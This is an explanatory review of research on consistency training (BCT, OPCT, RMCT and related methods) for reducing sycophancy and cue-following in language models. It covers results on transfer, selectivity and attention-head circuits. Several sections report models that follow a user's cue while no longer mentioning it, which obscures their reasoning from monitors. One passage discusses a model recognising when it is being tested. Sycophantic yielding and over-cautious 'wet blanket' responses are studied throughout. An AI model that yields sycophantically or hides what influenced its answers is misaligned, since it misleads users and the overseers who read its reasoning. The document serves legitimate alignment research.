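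### Correcting the model's own answers: OPCT

BCT trains the model only on continuing its own good answers, so the training data contain no examples of how to recover if a cue leads it to start arguing for the wrong option. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with on-policy consistency training (OPCT), which trains on responses that the current model writes to the cued prompt.

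Two copies of the model take part. The student sees the cued prompt and writes a response, while the frozen teacher sees the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. The training signal for a token is

δ = log *p*(token | cued prompt) − log *p*₀(token | clean prompt),

where *p* is the student's probability and *p*₀ the teacher's, both given the response so far. Suppose the student gives the user's option, C, a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives it 0.05. Then δ is log 12, or about 2.5, and training makes C less likely. If the student instead picks D, to which it gives 0.3 and the teacher 0.9, δ is about −1.1 and training makes D more likely.

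The average of δ over the student's responses is the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. BCT minimizes a KL divergence in the other direction, averaged over clean answers. Both divergences are lowest when the student's distribution of responses to the cued prompt matches the teacher's distribution for the clean prompt. Until they match, BCT penalizes the student for giving the teacher's answers low probability, while OPCT penalizes it for writing responses that the teacher would be unlikely to write.

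The teacher's prompt can also include information that the student's lacks. In one of their tasks, Han and colleagues give the teacher a prompt stating that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, then train the student to mention the danger without that information in its prompt. The method can only pass on behaviour that some prompt already elicits from the teacher. It also takes more compute than BCT, because the student must generate new responses at every step.

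### Matching rates: RMCT

BCT and OPCT compare whole responses, including parts that no one meant to change. A clean answer never mentions the cue, so training the model to copy it also trains the model not to mention the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that BCT-trained models mentioned the cue less often even when it had changed their answer. That makes the model's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

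Their method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), compares only how often the model shows one chosen behaviour, such as picking the cued option. For each question, the model answers the clean and cued prompts many times. Let *r* be the rate of the behaviour on the clean prompt and *p* the rate on the cued prompt. Let *T* be 1 if a particular response to the cued prompt shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The reward for that response is

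−(*p* − *r*) × (*T* − *p*).

If the model picks the cued option in 40% of its responses to the cued prompt and 5% of its responses to the clean one, the rewards are

- −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21 for a response that follows the cue;
- −(0.40 − 0.05) × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14 for any other response.

These average to zero over the cued responses, because 0.4 × 0.21 equals 0.6 × 0.14. The reinforcement-learning algorithm then rescales rewards within each group, so their signs and relative sizes matter more than their absolute sizes.

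The same text can receive different rewards at different stages of training. When the cued rate falls to 10%, the reward for a cue-following response is −0.045. The reward is zero when the cued and clean rates are equal, and positive when the cued rate is below the clean rate. A fixed penalty for following cues would instead keep pushing the cued rate down, even on a question where the cued option is right and the model would have chosen it anyway.

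Estimating rates takes many samples. Imran and colleagues trained on 64 questions with 128 responses to each of two prompts, or 16,384 responses, while their BCT runs used 2,048 cued examples. But the method does not need a clean prompt, because the target can be the average or lowest rate across several versions of a question. This helps when the unwanted feature can't be removed from the text.

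### A relational aim with a pointwise loss

A loss is pointwise if the score it gives each response does not depend on the other responses the model is producing. Most consistency training is pointwise by this definition.

| Method | What it matches | Text it trains on | Does a response's score depend on other sampled responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | The text of the clean answer | Clean answers, recorded before training | No |
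| ACT, AttCT, MLPCT | Activations or attention weights | Prompts only | No |
| OPCT | The probability of each token | The current model's answers to cued prompts | No |
| RMCT | The rate of a chosen behaviour | The current model's answers to both prompts | Yes |

In BCT, the comparison happens when the researchers build the dataset. After that, the algorithm is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it would run the same way if a person had written the target answers. BCT therefore can't detect changes in the clean behaviour. Suppose a model originally picks D on 70% of clean prompts, and BCT brings the cued rate to 70% but also raises the clean rate to 80%. The loss is then at its minimum, even though the two rates still differ. RMCT would detect the gap because it measures both rates afresh.

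A pointwise loss, which scores each answer separately, can still produce a relational property. Suppose a developer penalizes each answer by the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On questions that the model gets right 70% of the time, its average penalty is lowest when it states 70% confidence. The best strategy is therefore to be calibrated, which is a property of a set of answers.

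The designs suggest different expectations about transfer. As with inoculation prompting, the size of a fine-tuning update depends on how unlikely the model found the target. In BCT, the target is the model's own answer, so the largest updates should fall on the tokens that the cue made less likely. If a token had probability 0.9 on the clean prompt and 0.3 on the cued one, the factor 1 − *p* is 0.7 instead of 0.1. Training should therefore teach the model mostly about the cue and little about the question's subject, which is a reason to expect transfer to held-out questions. Transfer to held-out cue types would require different cues to affect the model through some of the same internal mechanisms. Nothing in the data concerns negation or transitivity, so any improvement on those relations would be a by-product.

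ACT and its variants should transfer to a new cue if the cue disturbs the same activations, but should do little for a cue that doesn't affect activations on the shared text. OPCT should help most when a cue leads the model into reasoning that never appears in the recorded answers. RMCT doesn't give the model specific wording to copy, so the model has less to memorize, but the reward also provides less information about how to resist the cue.

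Imran and colleagues report that RMCT matched or beat BCT on held-out cue types. This does not show that a relational reward generalizes better, because RMCT also trains on the current model's responses. Han and colleagues' comparison of OPCT with BCT favoured OPCT. Both of those methods match the whole clean answer, so their comparison is better evidence about the effect of the source of the responses. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the relational reward by comparing RMCT with reinforcement learning that gives every cue-following response a fixed penalty, using the same questions and number of samples.

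### Degenerate solutions and other objections

A useless model can satisfy many consistency functions. A model that answers "B" to every multiple-choice question is invariant to users' opinions, and one that refuses every request never contradicts itself. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has an expected calibration error of zero.

Pres and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that developers shouldn't train for consistency alone. They propose either training jointly for consistency, helpfulness and specificity, or adding consistency training afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The effectiveness of joint training depends on λ. Suppose *L* is accuracy, and the model has 80% accuracy and an expected consistency score of −0.3. Always answering "B" would give it 25% accuracy and a consistency score of 0. This useless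 strategy scores higher on the combined objective if 0.25 > 0.8 − 0.3λ, which is true when λ exceeds about 1.8.

A better consistency function also helps. Requiring opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation rules out blanket refusal, which a rule that only forbids contradictions would allow. For calibration, Pres and colleagues compare the model's stated confidence with its success rate over repeated attempts at the same question. If a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of its questions and 50% on the rest, always stating its average of 70% is wrong by 20 percentage points on every question. The function still needs an accuracy term, because a model can satisfy it by stating 0% confidence and deliberately answering every question wrongly.

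Frozen targets offer some protection here. BCT and OPCT penalize a model that answers "B" to everything, because the original model's clean answers were not all "B". RMCT is more exposed, since a model that refuses both prompts follows the cue at a rate of zero on each, leaving no gap for the reward to penalize. Imran and colleagues limit this risk with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. They also describe an optional reward, not used in their experiments, that holds the clean rate at its starting value. A frozen target does not help if the original behaviour was bad. Africa and Mani point out that a model can be consistently sycophantic or deceptive, and that training may reinforce any fault that persists when the prompt changes.

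Another objection is that the framework only moves the difficulty to writing the consistency function and collecting related prompts. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. This reply is convincing for paraphrases, but less so for sycophancy, where the hard part is deciding which prompts belong together. If a user says "I'm a pharmacist, and I think the dose is too high", someone has to decide whether the statement is evidence or only an opinion before requiring the answer to stay the same.

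Pres and colleagues concede that too much consistency could make a model rigid on tasks that require sensitivity to context, and they leave open when this happens. They argue that in high-stakes work, a model that reliably explains its own behaviour could be worth some loss of accuracy. They also raise the objection that larger general-purpose models have often made hand-built structure obsolete. They reply that consistency training constrains a model's outputs but not its architecture. This answers the worry about flexibility, but it doesn't show that larger models would stay inconsistent without such training.

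The most speculative objection Pres and colleagues raise is that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might favour a compact internal representation of what the model is and how people treat it. This could help a misaligned model recognize when someone is testing it. They do not think the objection is decisive, since a model that describes itself accurately should also be easier to oversee, but they recommend continued testing for deception and situational awareness in any model trained this way.

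## Does resistance to one kind of suggestion carry over to others?

The way BCT works gives more reason to expect transfer to new questions than to new cues, and the results of the first test of the method, in 2024, fit that expectation. Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a single cue, a user's suggestion that one of the options was right. On question sets not used in training, this cue caused 86% less biased reasoning than before training. For eight other cues, the average reduction was 37%.

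One of those eight cues is the challenge "Are you sure?". Another opens the prompt with example questions that are all answered incorrectly. A third uses a small black square to mark the right option in every example and then a wrong option in the test question. Several cues involve no user opinion, so the 37% measures resistance to misleading text in general, not just resistance to sycophancy.

More data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. BCT cut biased reasoning on held-out cues by 34% with only 2,000 cued examples in a training set of 100,000, compared with 38% by the same measure in the main run. Training on answers without step-by-step reasoning also made the model's reasoning less biased, but the reduction was 3.3 percentage points smaller than with full reasoning. Chua and colleagues infer that similar mechanisms bias the model whether or not it writes out its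 reasoning.

Chua and colleagues also checked for biased reasoning that a grader would struggle to catch in a single response. Biased reasoning is sometimes incoherent, as when the model argues for option D and then picks C, but often it is coherent and starts from false premises that favour the cued answer. They read 971 responses to hard exam questions, whose answers they could not judge themselves, and found coherent biased reasoning in 27.2% of those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. BCT reduced this to 15.1% without using an answer key.

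### New questions with the same cue

Irpan and colleagues tested more models, but only on the smallest change from training, which is new questions with the same kind of suggestion. They trained on questions from ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover school science and assorted reasoning problems, and added a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong answer. They tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, with the same kind of suggestion added. They compared BCT and ACT with DPO, and with fine-tuning on answers that Chua and colleagues had collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

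| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT | DPO | Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

BCT and ACT helped by 10 to 15 percentage points on every Gemma model. On Gemini, which had less room to improve, BCT gained three points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error.

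These scores overstate the effect of the suggestion, because a model can also pick the suggested option by ordinary mistake. Untrained Gemma 3 27B gets 18.6% of plain MMLU questions wrong. If the user's suggestion is chosen at random from the three wrong options, the model would pick that option about 6% of the time without any suggestion. With the suggestion it did so 32% of the time, so the suggestion accounts for about 26 points. After BCT it accounts for about 15 points, a reduction of 44%. The same calculation for the other four models gives reductions of 33% to 45%. All five are well below the 86% that Chua and colleagues found at the same distance from training. The reason is unclear, since the models, the training settings and the scoring all differ.

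Gemini may well have learned to resist the user's suggestions from GPT-3.5 Turbo's older answers too, while also becoming less accurate. After fine-tuning on them, it avoided the suggestion less often (81.4% of the time, down from 86.0%), but its accuracy on plain questions also fell, from 90.3% to 66.4%. That many mistakes would by themselves lead it to the suggested option about 11% of the time. After the same correction for these mistakes, the suggestion's own effect fell from about 11 percentage points to 7, the same as under BCT.

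DPO more than doubled the pull of the suggestion on Gemini, to about 23 points, although it had worked better than any other method on the smallest Gemma. Lost accuracy can't explain the increase, because Gemini's accuracy hardly changed (89.6%). One possible reason is that Gemini already gave good answers to most cued prompts. Many of its preference pairs would then have compared two acceptable answers, which teaches the model something other than resisting the user.

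In this experiment, the user's suggestion was wrong in both training and the test, so the scores can't show whether a model ignores the suggestion or avoids it.

### New cues

Imran and colleagues used a test that differed more from the training. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, on one type of cue, the distractor argument, in which the user passes on someone else's short argument for a wrong option and asks the model not to be swayed by it. The training questions came from two fairly easy collections, LogiQA and HellaSwag. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-written questions, and were paired with six types of cue, five of them absent from training.

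The test is difficult, and all the models, trained or not, scored between 10% and 18% on clean prompts, with differences within the margin of error. A drop in cue-following is therefore unlikely to come from better knowledge of the facts, as it could on an easier test.

The main measure was the share of questions on which the model chose the cued option with the cue but not without it. Imran and colleagues sampled one response to each prompt, so some of these switches happened by chance. A model that picks a given option 15% of the time regardless of the cue would appear to switch towards it on about 13% of questions (0.15 × 0.85) and away from it equally often. In the experiment, switches away from the cued option were rare compared with switches towards it, so the cue must have caused most of the latter.

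BCT and RMCT both reduced switching on distractor arguments in both models, and BCT reduced it more. On the five held-out cues, the two methods helped Llama equally. In GPT-OSS-20B, RMCT still helped on average on these cues, but BCT did not.

Most of BCT's failure came from one cue, the only one that spans several turns. The researchers ask the question, insert a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and then ask the model to explain its reasoning without anchoring on that answer. After BCT, GPT-OSS-20B stuck to the planted answer significantly more often than before training. The distractor-argument prompts contained no earlier answer from the assistant, so they did not train the model to reject one. That would explain why the model didn't improve on this cue, but not why it became worse.

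RMCT's advantage may also depend on training with only one type of cue. When Imran and colleagues trained on distractor arguments and wrongly labelled examples together, BCT and RMCT reduced switching on the held-out cues by similar amounts. Adding a second cue type may therefore improve BCT's transfer as much as switching to RMCT does, though one experiment with one pair of cues can't establish that.

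### Following a cue without mentioning it

Imran and colleagues also counted how often the response mentioned the cue on questions where the cue had switched the model's answer. Any text that would make no sense without the cue counted as a mention. BCT substantially reduced mentions in both models, and the reduction extended from distractor arguments to the held-out cues on average.

Control models trained on two copies of the clean prompt, instead of a clean and a cued one, mentioned cues about as often as the untrained models did. The loss of mentions therefore comes from training the model to give a clean response to a cued prompt, rather than from fine-tuning alone.

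A selection effect alone is unlikely to explain the fall in mentions under BCT. If training mostly fixed the cases where the model openly defers to the cue, the remaining switches would be those where it doesn't mention the cue, and the rate of mentions would fall even if the model had not learned to hide anything. But RMCT also reduced switching, and it did not significantly reduce mentions on any held-out cue. In GPT-OSS-20B it increased them on average, although it reduced that model's mentions of distractor arguments, the cue it was trained on.

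GPT-OSS-20B allows a rare comparison, within one training run, between a single-output behaviour (not mentioning the cue) and a relational property (not being swayed by it). After BCT, the model mentioned held-out cues less often, but on average it did not become more resistant to them. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model saw many more demonstrations of not mentioning the cue than of resisting it. Every target response in BCT's data leaves the cue unmentioned, but a target teaches resistance only on questions where the cue would have changed the answer.

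### From false claims to challenges

Results with the planted-answer cue suggest that resisting a user's opinion at the start of a conversation and standing by an answer later may be separate skills. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) directly tested transfer between the two in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. In one condition, the user challenges a correct answer, for example by saying "I don't think that's right, are you sure?". In the other, the user's question already contains a false claim.

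Their method, SMART, is not consistency training. It requires the correct answers, and it rewards the model for reasoning well towards them. First, a search procedure explores several possible continuations at each step of the model's reasoning, trying more of them where the model is less certain. Each step then earns a reward equal to the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer *Y*:

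*H*(*Y* | reasoning before the step) − *H*(*Y* | reasoning including the step),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A step that reduces the entropy from 1.5 bits to 0.9 earns 0.6, and a step that leaves the model less certain loses reward. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model on these step rewards plus a reward for a correct final answer.

The transfer tests used LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The table shows how often it answered correctly despite the user's suggestion, both after training on the kind of sycophancy being tested and after training on only the other kind. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here with a reward for only the final answer. The last row shows results for supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning that SMART's search produced.

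| Training method | Challenges, covered in training | Challenges, after training on false claims | False claims, covered in training | False claims, after training on challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 12.4% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| SMART | 51.6% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 35.2% |
| GRPO | 36.6% | 18.9% | 28.0% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on SMART's reasoning | 32.2% | 27.1% | 22.7% | 26.4% |

With SMART, resistance transferred in both directions. Training on challenges gave about 68% of the improvement on false claims that direct training gave, and training on false claims gave about 49% of the improvement on challenges. For GRPO, the figures were 35% and 27%. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of disagreement with false claims, an older approach, did much worse, leaving the model at 8.2% on challenges, below its untrained score.

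Beigi and colleagues attribute the transfer to the quality of the reasoning that the search finds, and the last row of the table supports this. Plain fine-tuning on that reasoning produced smaller gains overall, but they shrank less when the type of sycophancy changed. It even did slightly better on false claims after training on challenges alone, an odd result that suggests differences of a few points are noise.

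Rewording the challenge reduced SMART's score about as much as changing its type did. When the user said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", the score fell from 51.6% to 38.9%, losing about a third of the original gain. A slightly reworded training cue can therefore be as hard for the model as a cue of a different type, so researchers who test only one wording per type may misjudge how well the training generalizes.

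Knowledge also affects the scores, as well as resistance. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 59.6% under challenge after SMART training, while the untrained model scored 57.8% without a challenge. At least a little of that model's improvement must therefore come from answering the questions better.

Resistance can also carry over to correct suggestions. Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on disagreement accepted between 27% and 47% of these corrections, while SMART models accepted between 65% and 80%. Chua and colleagues found a related side effect of BCT, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to reproduce a user's text with its mistakes intact.

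Commercial models also show signs of overcorrection. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing) that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralize at the user too much. This comparison between two finished models does not show how far the effects of any particular training carried over. To judge that, readers need to know which tests resemble the training data. OpenAI provided some of this information in September, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training.

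### From cues to paraphrases

In their test furthest from training, Chua and colleagues used a held-out relation, paraphrase. A model that has learned to ignore irrelevant features of prompts in general should also answer more consistently when someone rewords the question. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the model's answers across them. Entropy is zero if every paraphrase gets the same answer and one bit if the answers split evenly between two options.

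GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.01 bits before fine-tuning and 1.10 after BCT. The control model, which had trained on its own clean answers to clean prompts, also scored 1.10, so the small increase evidently came from the fine-tuning and had nothing to do with the cues. GPT-4's score of 0.76 shows there was room for improvement, but BCT produced none.

This is only weak evidence against the conjecture of Pres and colleagues, because Chua and colleagues trained on a single relation with a single type of cue. But both relations here are invariances, and a model that had learned to answer the question and disregard the rest would have improved on both, so this model seems to have learned something narrower about suggestions.

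### Sycophancy learned from neutral data

Sycophancy can spread much further from its training data than resistance to it has so far. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces where in training sycophancy enters OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The researchers took 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly and challenged the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after the next stage, DPO. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the change.

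The DPO data contain almost nothing that looks like a cause of sycophancy, and if anything their visible content discourages it. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. A user corrects a fact in only 11 of those, and none of the replies is sycophantic. A language model judge found that 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

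The cause appears to be the choice of models that wrote the responses. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model gives in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues explain the transfer through the reward implicit in DPO, which for a response *y* is

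β ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)),

where *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ the frozen reference copy, and β a constant that sets the strength of the preference. If one model always writes the preferred response and another always writes the rejected one, the reward that best fits the data is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to *y*. The student therefore learns to favour whatever the first model is more likely to do than the second. If it extends this to conversations with a challenge, it will give in more often, although it never saw a challenge in training.

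This account predicts that the student's sycophancy should rise with ln(*s*₁/*s*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the rates at which the writers of the preferred and rejected responses give in. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of models, and the log-ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in sycophancy between students (*R*² = 0.76). The student trained on the original pair, which has a log-ratio of about 3.1, gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

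Training on the same neutral text can either instil sycophancy in the student or nearly eliminate it, depending on which response is labelled "preferred". Using this method to reduce sycophancy is hardly practical, because it trains the student to prefer the writing of a much weaker model.

It is less certain that the student learns sycophancy itself. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the log-ratio also tracks the difference in size between the two writers and many other differences that come with it, possibly including obedience. Several of the challenges are direct orders to correct the answer, and a student that has learned to follow instructions more faithfully would comply more often. Blank and colleagues used students of only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested sycophancy only through challenges to multiple-choice answers.

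The effect depends on contrasting two responses. Six other preference methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. This makes Gemini's result under DPO harder to explain, because the preferred response was Gemini's own clean answer. The contrast should have made the model less sycophantic, but it became more so.

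Blank and colleagues also tried filtering. They ranked examples by how closely the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses matched the change that DPO had caused, but removing the 60,000 top-ranked examples left the sycophancy in place. Training on a random 75,000 examples from the portion written by the two Qwen models reproduced it in full, so the signal is spread thinly across the data, much like the traits that Engels and Nanda could not filter out of Gemini's data.

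That figure also limits the comparison with anti-sycophancy training. BCT measurably affected held-out cues with 2,000 examples, while neutral data spread sycophancy widely but took far more examples to do so.

Blank and colleagues recommend that developers take preferred and rejected responses from models with similar levels of sycophancy, or from a large pool of models. The DPO stage of Tülu 3, another open model, used such a pool and slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the resulting model's sycophancy more than doubled.

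## Do models learn to judge a user's cue or only to ignore it?

If a test contains only wrong suggestions, as in the experiment by Irpan and colleagues, a model that judges suggestions gets the same score as one that ignores them. A test can distinguish the two only if it also includes correct suggestions. A model is selective if it resists wrong suggestions and still responds to correct ones.

Researchers often measure only whether a model resists a user's cue. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model changes a right answer to a wrong one after a user's rebuttal, from progressive sycophancy, in which it changes a wrong answer to a right one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where in training sycophancy emerges, focuses on the regressive kind because a change to the right answer is not clearly an error. *SycoBench-600*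 (Sinha, 2026) measured both kinds in seven widely used assistants and found that a model willing to change its answer is not necessarily selective about when it does.

A model that accepts 70% of all suggestions, right or wrong, accepts 70% of right ones and resists 30% of wrong ones, for a sum of 100%. A model that accepts only 10%, right or wrong, also gets 100% (10% plus 90%). A sum well above 100% is a sign of selectivity, because a model can't raise it just by accepting more or fewer suggestions regardless of whether they are right.

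To decide which cues to follow, a model could compare the suggested answer with what it already knows, weigh any evidence that comes with the suggestion, or consider how reliable the source is. A bare cue such as "I believe the answer is B" gives it little to use except its own knowledge.

### Right and wrong cues on the same questions

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, by Gupta, Zhang and Jin, compares BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same data. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's suggestion. The suggestion was right for 239 questions (20%). The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

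The study uses two main measures:

- **Harmful-cue following:** of the questions a model gets right on the clean prompt, the percentage on which it switches to a wrong option when a cue names that option.
- **Helpful-cue following:** of the questions a model gets wrong on the clean prompt, the percentage on which it switches to the correct option when a cue names it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin call a method selective if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least five percentage points and lowers helpful-cue following by at most half as much.

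The table's first two columns of figures show harmful-cue following on new questions, for the trained cue and for five cue types not used in training. The last two columns come from a separate test on questions the model got wrong without a cue. They show how often the model chose the suggested option before and after training, when that option was correct and when it was another wrong one.

| Model and method | Trained cue | Held-out cue types | Correct cue, same questions | Wrong cue, same questions |
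|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 49% | 55% | | |
| Gemma, BCT | 12% | 42% | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24% | 48% | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 26% | 49% | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9% | 28% | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, untrained | 56% | 42% | | |
| Llama, BCT | 35% | 42% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 24% | 33% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 27% | 35% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
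| Llama, RMCT | 4% | 19% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Every method made both models follow the trained cue less, but correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The untrained models were barely selective on these questions, so they had little selectivity to lose, and training did not add any. The share of right cues they accepted plus the share of wrong cues they resisted was between 102% and 110% before training and between 100% and 107% after. A model that accepted right and wrong cues equally often would score 100%.

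The training objectives explain much of this. A model can minimize all four losses by ignoring the cue. Even when the cue was right, BCT trained the model to repeat the answer it gave without the cue, and that answer was often wrong.

Whether this matters in practice depends on how often users are right. Suppose training lowers harmful-cue and helpful-cue following by the same amount, *d*. The model alone is right with probability *a*, and the user is right with probability *q*, independently of the model. Training then prevents wrong suggestions from spoiling a share *a*(1 − *q*)*d* of answers, but also stops right suggestions from correcting a share (1 − *a*)*qd*. The gain exceeds the loss exactly when *a* is greater than *q*, so ignoring cues indiscriminately improves accuracy when users are right less often than the model and reduces it when they are right more often.

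The effect was weaker on the held-out cue types than on the trained cue, and the averages hide changes in opposite directions. BCT made Llama less likely to repeat a planted earlier answer but more likely to accept a short argument for a wrong option (74% of the time, up from 51%), so its average did not change. RMCT transferred best on both models, but much of its advantage on Gemma came from favouring "D", which the model answered on 54% of clean questions. A model that favours D follows cues for other letters less often. At most of the learning rates tried on Gemma, RMCT collapsed to a constant answer, the degenerate solution that its reward permits.

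Gupta, Zhang and Jin wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 scored predictions held. They correctly predicted that every method would lower helpful-cue following in every training run, but were wrong that BCT would transfer best on Gemma. They did not plan the comparison on the same questions in advance, so the evidence that right and wrong cues lose equal influence is more exploratory than the evidence that right cues lose some influence.

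### Moving the cue

In training, the cue always came before the question. In tests, ACT reduced Llama's harmful-cue following by 93% when the cue was in that position and by 70% when it came just before the answer options, but by only 10% when it came just after them and 7% when it came at the end of the prompt. AttCT showed the same pattern. After BCT, Llama followed cues at the end of the prompt about a fifth more often than the untrained model did.

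RMCT on Llama was the exception, removing 97% of harmful-cue following at the front and still 62% at the end. On Gemma, RMCT removed only 10% at the end after a correction for the preference for D, although it had seemed to hold up fairly well before the correction.

New wordings made much less difference. When the cue came before the options, most methods reduced the influence of unfamiliar wordings about as much as that of wordings similar to the 51 templates used in training. A test that only rewords the cue could therefore suggest broad transfer even if the model still follows the same sentence when it appears a few lines further down.

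Running BCT with the cue in all four places made both models follow cues at the end of the prompt less often. Gemma's reduction rose from 18% to 93%, and Llama, which had followed these cues more than the untrained model did, now followed them 55% less. But Llama's reduction for cues at the front fell from 72% to 38%, and neither model became selective about which cues it followed.

### The heads that carry the cue

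Gupta, Zhang and Jin had previously found a small circuit of attention heads, already present after pretraining, that carries cues to the answer. Its reader heads attend to the cued letter from the position where the model writes its answer, and its writer heads carry much of the cue's effect on that answer. To test whether consistency training removes this circuit, the researchers took cases in which a trained model still followed a wrong cue and replaced the activations of seven heads in Gemma, or three in Llama, with those from the same question without the cue.

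This restored the correct answer in 60% to 91% of cases, compared with 82% for untrained Gemma and 65% for untrained Llama. Replacing random heads in the same layers restored it in at most 12%. The circuit therefore still works after training, but this was tested only on cases that training failed to fix.

In a second experiment, the researchers examined the successes by copying attention weights from a trained model into the original, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced between 49% and 73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These two methods seem to work mainly by weakening the signal before it reaches the circuit. This would help explain why a cue in an untrained position still gets through, although no experiment tested this explanation directly.

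Further training on ordinary instructions brought some cue following back. After 125 steps, Gemma had lost 19% to 45% of its improvement on the trained cue and Llama 29% to 67%, depending on the method. But the same training also made the untrained models follow cues more, and no method shows a clear relapse on the trained cue beyond that general rise.

### Trying to make BCT selective

Gupta, Zhang and Jin tried two alternative kinds of training target, and neither made BCT selective. Bayes-BCT treats the user as right with some fixed probability. With four options and a user who is right 80% of the time, the suggestion multiplies the odds of the suggested option by 12. If the model originally gave that option a probability of 5%, it becomes the training target 39% of the time, and if the model gave it 40%, it becomes the target 89% of the time. These targets should in principle teach a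 model to accept the suggestions it finds plausible. The other variant, gold-gated BCT, uses the answer key so that every target is correct.

On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced helpful-cue following 1.26 times as much as harmful-cue following. The ratio was 1.45 for Bayes-BCT and 1.06 for gold-gated BCT, both well above the 0.5 that would count as selective. Both variants mostly weakened the training's effect on both helpful and harmful cues.

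The researchers also trained a control on BCT's target answers with no cues in the prompts. On Gemma, the control reduced following of the trained cue by about two thirds as much as BCT did, so much of BCT's benefit there came from fine-tuning the model on its own answers, not from seeing cues. On Llama, the control followed the trained cue slightly more often than the untrained model did.

The main limitation is that both models are small and answered with only a letter. BCT and RMCT are meant for models that reason step by step, which might check a suggestion before accepting it. There is some evidence that the problem extends to larger reasoning models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin report that Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's, and that these models also agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

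### Pressure and evidence

A bare suggestion contains no argument, so a developer could reasonably want a model to ignore it even when it is right. Training that makes a model ignore evidence is harder to defend. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in two-turn conversations. If the model's first answer is right, the user proposes a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. A change to a wrong answer counts as unsupported yielding. If the first answer is wrong, the researchers supply a reference note that supports the correct one, and a change to the correct answer counts as rational updating.

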